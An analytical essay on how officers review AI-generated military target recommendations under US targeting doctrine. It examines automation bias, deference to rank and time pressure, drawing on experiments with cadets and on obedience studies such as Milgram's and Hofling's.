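# Rank, Deference and Human Review of AI Target Recommendations

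## How a recommended target reaches approval

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action for a human to accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to recommend people, objects or places as targets for attack, often with a score or a rank in a list. Officers check the recommendation, and an approving commander, the officer with authority to order the attack, accepts or refuses it.

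The US government presents that human decision as the safeguard. In May 2026, Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The safeguard has value only if the people who check recommendations can refuse them and sometimes do. They decide inside a hierarchy, often under a commander who wants an answer quickly.

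The newest public edition of the US manual on joint targeting is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon has revised it at least twice since, in September 2024 and April 2026, so details of the steps below may have changed.

### One recommendation and the people who handle it

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an illustrative case in which intelligence analysts ask an AI system to find and rank targets in their area. The system combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts by civilians about unusual military movement. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each target.

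A targeting officer picks the vehicles from the list and asks for strike options. The system pairs available aircraft or other weapons platforms with suitable munitions. New intelligence then suggests that the vehicles are about to leave, so the officer asks for options that use only forces already on station. Those forces carry a munition with a larger blast radius, which raises the risk to civilians. The commander has to weigh that risk against the chance that the vehicles escape.

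The analyst judges what the evidence shows. The targeting officer builds the case for an attack and matches the target to a weapon. A legal adviser, called a judge advocate in the US forces, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when a force may fire. The approving commander, or "target engagement authority" in US usage, decides whether to attack.

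### The checks, in order

The analyst or targeting officer first opens an electronic folder on the vehicles and fills it with intelligence. When the folder meets the command's quality standard, the vehicles go on a list of candidate targets. Much of the intelligence may come from other agencies, but under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the joint force that wants the target remains responsible for ensuring it is good enough. An analyst can hold a target back at this point by declining to put it forward, but the manual describes no veto if a superior wants it on the list anyway.

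The next step is vetting, which checks whether the intelligence about a proposed target is accurate, for example whether these are military vehicles or farm trucks under tarpaulin. The 2018 manual makes this check optional. The commander requests it from the intelligence agencies for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity, or with a possible civilian use alongside the military one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reasonably argue that vetting everything would exhaust the agencies and draw attention away from the risky cases. However, the agencies' answers "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target." And if the first analysis makes farm trucks look like an ordinary military target, nobody has a reason to request the check that would reveal the mistake.

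Validation is the check that attacking the target is lawful, permitted by the rules in force and useful to the mission. A board or similar body usually carries it out, and a target that fails does not move to the list of targets open to attack. The joint force commander has final responsibility for validation and may delegate it. The legal adviser takes part but only advises. *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (Lawfare, 2022), by a former Navy lawyer, opens with a film scene that the writer says resembles the real work. A commander wants to strike a house where bombers are preparing an attack, and a girl is standing outside. The lawyer tells the commander that someone higher up must approve the strike, but does not forbid it.

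That referral depends on collateral damage estimation, the forecast of harm to civilians and civilian property from a given weapon at a given point. Trained and certified staff produce the estimate from past data, intelligence and computer models. According to the same lawyer, the method does not account for civilians who happen to pass through or for secondary explosions. The estimators cannot stop an attack, and the manual bars commanders from deciding on the numbers alone. But when the concern exceeds criteria set for the theatre, the decision passes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Because the estimate can take the decision away from the commander, anyone in a hurry has a reason to prefer a low figure.

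The commander considers planned targets as a draft list and can approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. By then, targeting staff have condensed each target's folder into a brief, and planners normally present the commander with a summary of the whole plan. The vehicles may be one line among many. The Joint Chiefs also caution commanders that removing a single target can make an entire list ineffective. That is sound advice for campaigns, where targets often depend on each other, but it also leaves whoever wants to remove a target with the burden of justifying it.

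After approval, the forces that carry out the attack must still confirm the target's identity, and the attack can be cancelled if the situation on the ground changes.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The full sequence is used in deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about in advance. The former Navy lawyer says it takes several weeks or months. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become reachable, during current operations. In a "strike cell", a room staffed around the clock by operations, intelligence and legal personnel, the same work may take hours or only minutes.

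The legal standard is the same in dynamic targeting as in planned targeting, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept in their manual that staff may know less about a dynamic target before the attack. Operations personnel validate the target on the spot, without waiting for a board. The Joint Chiefs also favour giving authority to whichever command post has the best information and direct contact with the weapon's crew, so the decision moves down the hierarchy as time runs short. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can find, identify and attack a target with much less coordination.

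The former lawyer writes in Lawfare that the vast majority of US targeting in the two decades before 2022 was dynamic. The lawyer adds that reviews of civilian casualties found mistakes more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones. Self-defence strikes face even fewer restrictions than dynamic ones. The *New York Times* accused some US strike cells of labelling attacks as self-defence to avoid the process. The lawyer repeats the allegation but does not confirm it.

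The vehicles in the example enter the system as a planned target but become a dynamic one when news arrives that they are about to move. They then get a shorter review, just as the risk to civilians rises and the decision becomes harder.

### What the software supplies, and what it leaves out of view

The system contributes at nearly every stage. It detects objects in imagery, assigns confidence scores, produces the ranked list, drafts strike options and, in the memo's example, estimates civilian harm. US commands already work this way with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which moves detections into a queue for commanders.

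A ranked list shows what the system found and placed high, but not which candidates it dropped or why these vehicles rank above others. A 90 percent confidence level, for example, could rest on three separate sources or on one source that reached the system by three routes. Listing the sources helps if somebody has time to open them. The strike options have the same limit, because an officer choosing among three drafts may not consider an unlisted option, such as waiting an hour.

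Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it." Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reach a similar view from Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that software its users describe as a mere aid now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Human staffs also filter and rank, and commanders have always worked from summaries, but a commander can ask the analyst who wrote a summary what was left out. With a machine ranking, the analyst may know no more than the commander does.

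### What the rules require

The principal US policy on lethal autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed in November 2012. The Department of Defense revised it in January 2023 but kept the central requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

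Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. A more basic problem is that the directive may not cover target recommendations. Breaking Defense quotes it as covering autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems". Software that ranks targets for an officer does not fire weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive as excluding it. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software.

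Other rules do cover such software. Lyngaas notes that the Pentagon's 2020 guidelines on using AI contain nearly the same phrase about appropriate judgment. The law of armed conflict also holds commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties, whatever tools they use. But these rules don't set a minimum time for review or a minimum amount of evidence the reviewer must see. A commander could approve the vehicles after looking at the summary for ten seconds and still claim to have exercised appropriate judgment.

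The Pentagon also approved a revision of its targeting manual in April 2026, without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the revision, and NDTV carried the report that June. A new chapter on the future of targeting states that humans initiate actions in current practice, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that future war may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere, the manual warns against over-reliance on AI output, keeps commanders responsible for the law of war, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

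The chapter describes a possible future, not who approves strikes today. Still, the shift from initiating to monitoring would matter a great deal for refusal, because an action would go ahead unless an officer said no, instead of waiting for an officer to say yes. An officer who was unsure, distracted or reluctant to speak would in effect have approved it.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still arguing in late July over what the update should contain. The deadline fell in early September, and no replacement for the directive appears to be public as of early October. A new text may exist unreported, since the April doctrine stayed out of the news for two months. Congress may also act. A Senate committee's draft defence bill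 for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for autonomous weapons and for military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Covering military AI would help, but "appropriate" would still be undefined.

### Four conditions for a real review

A review is a formality when it would have ended in approval whatever the evidence showed. For a review to be more than that, the reviewer needs:

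1. enough information, meaning the evidence behind the recommendation and its weak points as well as the score;
2. enough time to examine that evidence and to ask for more;
3. the competence to judge it, which includes knowing how the software tends to go wrong;
4. freedom to refuse, so that a "no" has an effect and does not cost the officer so much that nobody would say it.

All four conditions are necessary. An expert who has the whole folder but no time is about as poorly placed to judge a target as a novice with plenty of time. Even when all four are met, the review may not be careful, because an officer who is able to refuse a target may still approve it without examining the folder.

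The US process tends to divide these conditions among different people. The analyst knows the evidence best but has no power to refuse, while the commander, who has that power, sees a summary. The legal adviser knows the law but depends on others for the facts. A doubt about the vehicles can therefore stop the strike only if someone who has seen the problem reports it to a superior with the authority to act on it.

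### Three causes of deference

Reviewers may approve a recommendation they ought to question for three different reasons. They may trust the machine and believe it is right. Psychologists call the harmful form of this trust automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. Reviewers may also doubt the recommendation but approve it out of obedience, because they believe the commander wants it approved. Or they may trust neither the machine nor the commander's judgment, and approve because the organisation demands speed and forty more recommendations are waiting.

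Pressure for speed comes from President Trump, who directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). That order does not call for faster target approval, but the April doctrine anticipates that AI will "increase the tempo of operations." At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning does not measure how often this happens.

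Trust in the machine, deference to rank and time pressure all appear in the records as an approval. Telling them apart requires asking what would have changed the outcome. If the officer would have challenged the same claim from a human analyst, the cause is trust in the machine. If the officer would have objected had the commander not already shown a preference, the cause is deference to rank. If another half hour would have led to a refusal, the cause is time pressure. In practice the causes mix, because a hurried officer has more reason to rely on the score and less opportunity to raise a doubt with a superior.

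The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can do nothing for another. Training officers in how the software fails addresses misplaced trust, but it is of little use to a lieutenant who has already seen the error and will not contradict a colonel. That officer needs a way to object that the colonel cannot punish or ignore. Neither measure gives reviewers more time for each target. That requires more reviewers, fewer recommendations or a commander willing to let some targets go. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list automation bias, confirmation bias, handing over reasoning to the system and loss of skill among the ways institutions fail, but they do not include rank. They also call for careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, which would add to the workload. Without more staff or a slower pace, reviewers could end up signing more approvals without examining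 the targets any more closely.

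## Whether military reviewers trust AI recommendations too much

An analyst at a screen makes the first check on a recommended target, such as the concealed vehicles, before the commander has expressed a view. If the analyst forwards a wrong recommendation, the most likely of the three causes of deference is misplaced trust in the machine. This cause is also the easiest to study, because researchers need only one person, one screen and some advice they know is wrong.

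The worry that people trust automated recommendations too much comes from aviation. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had pilots deal with a simulated engine fire. Of the pilots with a faulty automated checklist, 75 percent followed it and made an error, compared with 25 percent of those with a traditional checklist.

Legal and ethical scholars often assume that officers will defer to AI target recommendations. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they frequently do so without evidence, and that people in high-risk settings are often reluctant to rely on machines. Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion when the machine is right or more reliable than the alternative. Distrusting a correct machine can lead to deaths. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes,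 the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and trusted its own mistaken judgement.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues saw reasons why officers might or might not trust AI too much. Officers who have to decide quickly, know the limits of their own judgement and have little technical training might rely on it too heavily. But cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point study AI, practise high-stakes decisions and expect to use such tools in combat, which might make them less likely to do so.

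The researchers tested 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds.

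In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an identification, and participants could keep their first answer or change it. The researchers varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. The main results use the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds, the researchers had completely hidden one of the three features, so participants could not check the advice by eye.

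| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The first two rows show the same behaviour as a share of different totals. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 percent. But only about half of those trials had wrong advice, and 20 out of about 258 is nearly 8 percent. The regression uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

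The higher figures are more useful for target review because a commander needs to know what happens when the machine is wrong. At the cadets' rate, about one wrong recommendation in twelve would persuade the reviewer. Nobody has shown that this rate applies to real targets. It is uncertain even for aircraft identification because it is based on so few lapses, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

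The third row is much weaker evidence than it looks. Kahn and colleagues counted any failure to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion, though they acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer. A larger problem is that many cadets may have already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Cadets failed to switch to correct advice 229 times. If only about 258 trials had correct advice, they would have rejected it almost nine times in ten, which is less plausible given that they got 77 percent right during practice. These counts can't establish the researchers' conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

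Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made no significant difference. Deferring more to an adviser described as well tested is sensible if the description is true, but an analyst who hears that a targeting system has passed extensive tests may be unable to confirm it.

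The design probably also made bad advice easier to resist than it would be in targeting, because participants committed to their own answers before they saw the machine's. An analyst with a ranked list sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one. The experiment could not detect the other form of automation bias, overlooking what the machine did not flag, because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice.

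### Whether knowledge of AI explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training and education made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. They draw on Horowitz and Kahn (2024), who gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Automation bias in that study followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding and people with more knowledge judge theirs more accurately. The cadets started with more knowledge of AI. Of the 236 cadets, 33 answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, compared with only 25 of the 9,000 adults.

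The regression gives this explanation little support. After it controls for whether participants were cadets or civilians, their background in AI, attitudes to AI and practice scores do not predict who followed wrong advice. Knowledge may still matter, because a linear regression could miss a pattern that rises and then falls. But the cadets also differed from the civilians in their military training, in how the academy had selected them and perhaps in how seriously they took the task, so an armed force could not count on getting the same results by giving its analysts a short course on AI.

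The samples also come from different years. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools spread widely in between. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising an aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is right about the task, but the experiment measures how people respond to advice from an AI, which could have changed over three years. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the later date.

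Answers to the attitude questions show that enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to deference. Cadets found AI more exciting than civilians did and saw more beneficial uses for it, but they tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians tended to agree. Kahn and colleagues note a similar mix of views in earlier work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that US military cadets trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

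Officers' approval is also a poor guide to their trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. Approving a technology for use is a different decision from approving a target, but if officers can approve a technology they do not trust, they may also approve the targets it recommends.

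### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky simulated the analyst's real work much more closely. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, with the same interface and functions. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

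According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations. His summary doesn't give the size of the gap, so it is unclear how many decisions it would change.

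This study is the best evidence against the claim that military personnel simply obey the machine. The sample is large, the participants belong to an armed force whose reported use of such systems started much of the debate, and they considered strikes on people rather than pictures of aircraft. If soldiers generally tended to believe a computer over a colleague, the tendency should have appeared here.

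Comparing approval rates for human and AI recommendations cannot establish how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose reviewers approve 80 percent of the strikes a human analyst recommends and 70 percent of those the AI system recommends. They are warier of the system, but they may still approve most of its wrong recommendations. They may also trust the analyst too much, which would make their caution towards the system an improvement rather than a bias. To find out whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, researchers need to compare approval rates for each.

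The researchers say that features explaining the system's output reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation. A commenter on Schneier's post, who had evidently read the paper, writes that the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. Participants may have examined those data and made better judgements, or they may have found them reassuring and approved more strikes without judging any better. Explanations help only if they let reviewers discover when a recommendation is wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

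Another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they were being studied. This is a fair doubt about any experiment of this kind, since soldiers who know that researchers will study their answers have a reason to be careful, particularly when the subject is civilian deaths. An analyst on an ordinary night shift may not expect anyone to review the decision.

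### When the evidence is no longer in view

Civilians showed far more deference in a simulated drone campaign, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Each trial began with eight images, each shown for less than a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, which agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could revise the identification and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and did not tell them whether their earlier answers had been correct.

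In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before the robot's advice to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues repeated the task online with 423 people, who reversed in 67.3 percent of such cases. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

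The robot's lifelike appearance, which targeting software lacks, explains little of the effect. When the researchers replaced the humanoid with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, people still reversed their answers 65.1 percent of the time. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to change their answers. The researchers take this as a sign that people followed the robot at least partly because they thought it was competent, not only because they wanted to conform.

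These percentages are not directly comparable with the cadets' figures, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the adviser disagreed with the participant. Their task models a decision made with no evidence left to consult, and they caution that it does not model how the military identifies targets. People who deferred to the robot had started with an average confidence of about 49 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who did not. An unsure person has some reason to listen to a partner they believe is competent, but these participants were mistaken to assume the robot was competent, since it had never shown that it was.

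Australian officer cadets who could see the evidence for themselves appear to have ignored the labels a machine might give them. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, showed 81 cadets short video clips of a stranger near friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a simulated remote gun and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were false. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

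False labels did not make participants' decisions worse, which is reassuring, but correct labels did not improve them either. In one series of clips, participants made the right decision much less often when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, so they made many mistakes that accurate labels could have prevented. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

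Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees discounted the labels because the briefing had warned them of possible errors and because people prefer what they can see for themselves. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also described itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. The preference for seeing fits both experiments better, because the Australian trainees were watching the person on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol.

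If that explanation is right, a reviewer's place in the chain of command affects how much they defer. An analyst who opens the imagery of the vehicles can compare it with the label and see a farm truck. A commander who has only a line of text and a confidence level is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. No experiment has compared analysts and commanders in this way, but the explanation suggests that showing reviewers the evidence may help more than warning them again that the software makes mistakes.

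### Months with the same adviser

All of these tasks were short. The median West Point cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, while an analyst in a targeting cell may use one system every day for a year.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing prolonged use. For three months, 62 US military cadets took part in command-and-control exercises, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The advisers helped with tasks such as threat analysis and target validation. At the end, the cadets faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians.

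About 49 percent of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did about 48 percent of those with a human adviser. The adviser then made the opposite case, for protecting civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again.

After three months with the cadets, the robot had no more influence on them than a human colleague did, but both had a great deal. The cadets also changed back easily, which is as troubling as their first change because it suggests that some would follow whichever advice came last. But the experiment provides little evidence about wrong target recommendations, because the dilemma had no correct answer. The researchers did not pose it at the start of the three months, so they could not show how trust developed. They also had no group without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway on a second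 look.

Other research suggests that a system's good record can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time, and no armed force would keep a targeting system with that record. An analyst whose system is right for 95 days and wrong on the 96th has much more reason to stop checking the imagery.

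Reviewers may also learn to repeat an AI's mistakes. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task made no fewer errors after the researchers took the AI away, and they also carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. If analysts learn in the same way, an armed force cannot restore their independent judgement by switching off the recommendations for a day. An analyst who has spent months with software that wrongly classes covered trucks as military vehicles may make the same mistake without it.

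### What the experiments leave out

The participants in these military experiments had no commander waiting for an answer. West Point cadets received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey, whatever they decided about the aircraft. They could contradict the AI without contradicting someone who would later evaluate them. The teammate in the scenario only offered advice, whereas a colonel might already have told the staff to expect a strike by noon. Psychologists have studied how people behave when they must justify decisions to a superior, but that research concerns a cause of deference other than trust in a machine.

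The tasks also had no quota and no backlog. The 7-second limit put pressure on each identification, but the cadets made only ten, and refusing a recommendation did not put them behind schedule. When an analyst has forty recommendations waiting, each careful check leaves less time for the rest. Fatigue adds to the problem late in a shift, when accepting a plausible score takes less effort than looking for a reason to reject it. Shereshevsky himself considers the speed and scale at which these systems produce targets a more profound risk than automation bias, although he bases that view on theory, not experiments.

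Kahn and colleagues recognise part of this gap. They write that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior decisions are at fault, not the individual operator's automation bias. They propose testing this with teams in a laboratory. Such a test could include a superior with a known preference, a target number for the shift and recommendations the researchers know are wrong. Researchers would also need to record what each participant privately believed before answering, to separate those who missed an error from those who noticed it and kept quiet.

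## What rank does to an officer's objection

Suppose an analyst opens the imagery of the concealed vehicles and suspects that they are farm trucks. The software's recommendation still stands until a superior hears the doubt and acts on it. If the analyst says nothing, or mentions the doubt and then gives way, misplaced trust in the software does not explain it, because the software has not misled the analyst. Obedience to superiors is a more likely explanation.

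### Contradicting the commander as well as the machine

Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, applies a standard theory of authority to military software in an article for the Modern War Institute. In this theory, people draw authority from their position, their expertise, their personal relationships, and their power to coerce or reward. Hawkins argues that an AI system mainly has the authority of an expert, since nobody yet reports to a machine. A commander also has authority of position, and gives the software some of that authority by adopting it. Once the commander has asked for the system's list and planned the day around it, an analyst who rejects the vehicles also questions the commander's decision to rely on it.

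Refusing also takes more work than approving. An analyst can justify an approval with the score and the sources already in the folder, and nobody is likely to ask for more. To refuse, the analyst has to explain what is wrong, perhaps with only an impression that the shape under the tarpaulin is too short for a missile launcher. If the commander asks why the system gave the target a 90 percent confidence score, the analyst may have no answer. Hawkins notes that people with enough expertise to audit a system's output rarely work alongside it.

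Judges in Kentucky, who had no superior waiting for their approval, freely rejected a machine's advice. A 2011 state law required them to consult a risk-assessment tool when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. According to *Computer says no* (Weggemans 2025), following the tool would have released 90 percent of defendants without a money bond, but judges granted such release in fewer than a third of cases. They were also more likely to override the tool and impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white defendants.

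### What the obedience experiments found

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports the best-known evidence on obedience. Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. The experimenter told each man to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock after every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time from 15 volts up to 450. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, then stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

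Fourteen psychology students had predicted, on average, that 1.2 percent of people would continue to the highest shock. Of the 40 men, 26, or 65 percent, did so, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many of them sweated, trembled and stuttered. They obeyed without feeling sure they were right, so a reviewer's signature is poor evidence that the reviewer agrees. They also had little to lose by stopping, since Milgram had told them they could keep the $4.50 fee whatever happened.

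*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent obeyed to the end, so the 65 percent figure is not a general rate of obedience. Obedience depended partly on how legitimate and directive the experimenter was, how far away he was, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. Refusing a commander should be harder than refusing a psychologist, because a commander's authority is more legitimate and he or she may be in the same room, but a colleague who objects first should make it easier.

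Participants in such experiments have continued to obey since the 1960s. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a shorter version that stopped at 150 volts. In the condition where participants only checked the learner's answers, 36 of 40 pressed every switch. Milgram's experiment went to a much higher voltage, so the two rates are not comparable.

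Charles Hofling's 1966 hospital study is closer to target review, because a careful subordinate could find the mistake in the order. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher posing as a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label set a daily maximum of 10. The nurses had never met him, hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose, and an observer stopped them.

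About half of those 21 nurses had failed to check the dose and had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed it but deferred to the doctor's expertise, assuming that a doctor's dose must be safe. Among analysts who approve the farm trucks, some may likewise fail to check, while others notice a problem but defer.

A later study found much less obedience than Hofling had. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses in the name of a doctor they knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug familiar to them. The nurses could consult colleagues, and only two prepared to give the overdose. Because Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once, we can't tell which mattered most. Like those nurses, an officer usually knows the person giving the order and has colleagues nearby. But a targeting system's score may be more like Hofling's unfamiliar drug, because the officer has little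 basis for judging when it looks wrong.

In Hofling's study, a separate group of 33 nurses and student nurses read about the situation, and 31 said they would refuse. They were mostly students at another hospital, so the comparison is rough. Still, an armed force should not rely heavily on its officers' confident assurances that they would challenge a bad target.

### Obeying because the purpose seems right

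Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that people obey when they identify with an authority's purpose and believe that what they are doing matters. They dispute the usual lesson from Milgram, that people follow orders blindly. They point out that Milgram's participants tended to go on when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice.

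That evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the experimenter gave the direct order only after three other phrases had failed. The people who heard it were already resisting and might have refused whatever he said next. Other findings fit the argument better. Obedience fell when Milgram moved the study from Yale to commercial premises, where participants had less reason to feel they were serving science. *Shock Treatment* describes a test in which observers read Milgram's accounts of the different versions of his study and estimated how far each would lead people to identify with the experimenter. Obedience was higher in the versions with higher estimates. However, Milgram never measured identification, so this finding rests on estimates made decades later.

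People who obey also give other reasons. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* asked participants why they had followed orders to give shocks. They cited serving science 31 times out of 70. Some said it was normal to follow an order, and others said the pain was tolerable.

If Haslam and Reicher are even partly right, a commander can get an approval without threatening anyone. Officers usually believe in their mission far more strongly than volunteers believe in a memory experiment. A commander who says the vehicles will fire on friendly troops tonight gives the analyst a good reason to want the strike. Objecting can then feel like letting comrades down, even if the commander would have welcomed the objection.

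Identifying with a group can also support an objection. In a simulated prison that Haslam and Reicher ran for the BBC, prisoners who came to identify with one another successfully challenged the guards. Loyalty to the unit gives an analyst a reason to speak up if the analyst believes that the unit's purpose includes not killing farmers and that colleagues agree.

### What carries over to trained officers

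Officers differ from these participants in their training and legal duties. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, note that soldiers are legally required to follow orders but also to disobey illegal ones, and that refusing an illegal order takes considerable courage in practice.

The duty to refuse is strongest when an order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that an ordinary person would find it obviously illegal. The standard example is an order to shoot prisoners. An order to strike what the target folder lists as military vehicles looks lawful, and an analyst who objects suspects, but is not certain, that the folder is wrong. The law does not specify how much doubt is enough for a junior officer to hold up a strike, so the duty to refuse is least useful for the kind of doubt that target review is meant to catch.

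Officers also differ from Milgram's participants in ways that could make refusal easier or harder. They have practised recognising unlawful acts, which should help them to refuse. But an officer may work for the same colonel for another year, while Milgram's participants could walk out and never see the experimenter again. The colonel waits for an answer that everyone in the room expects to be yes, but no one orders the analyst to approve the vehicles.

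The obedience rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how often officers would obey. The findings that do apply to officers are that people can doubt an instruction, feel distressed by it and still carry it out, and that changes in the setting greatly affect how many do so. Selecting braver officers may not help much. Weggemans reports that research has found few reliable personality differences between people who obeyed in Milgram's experiments and people who refused, although those who refused scored higher on social responsibility.

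### Whether officers feel that a decision is theirs

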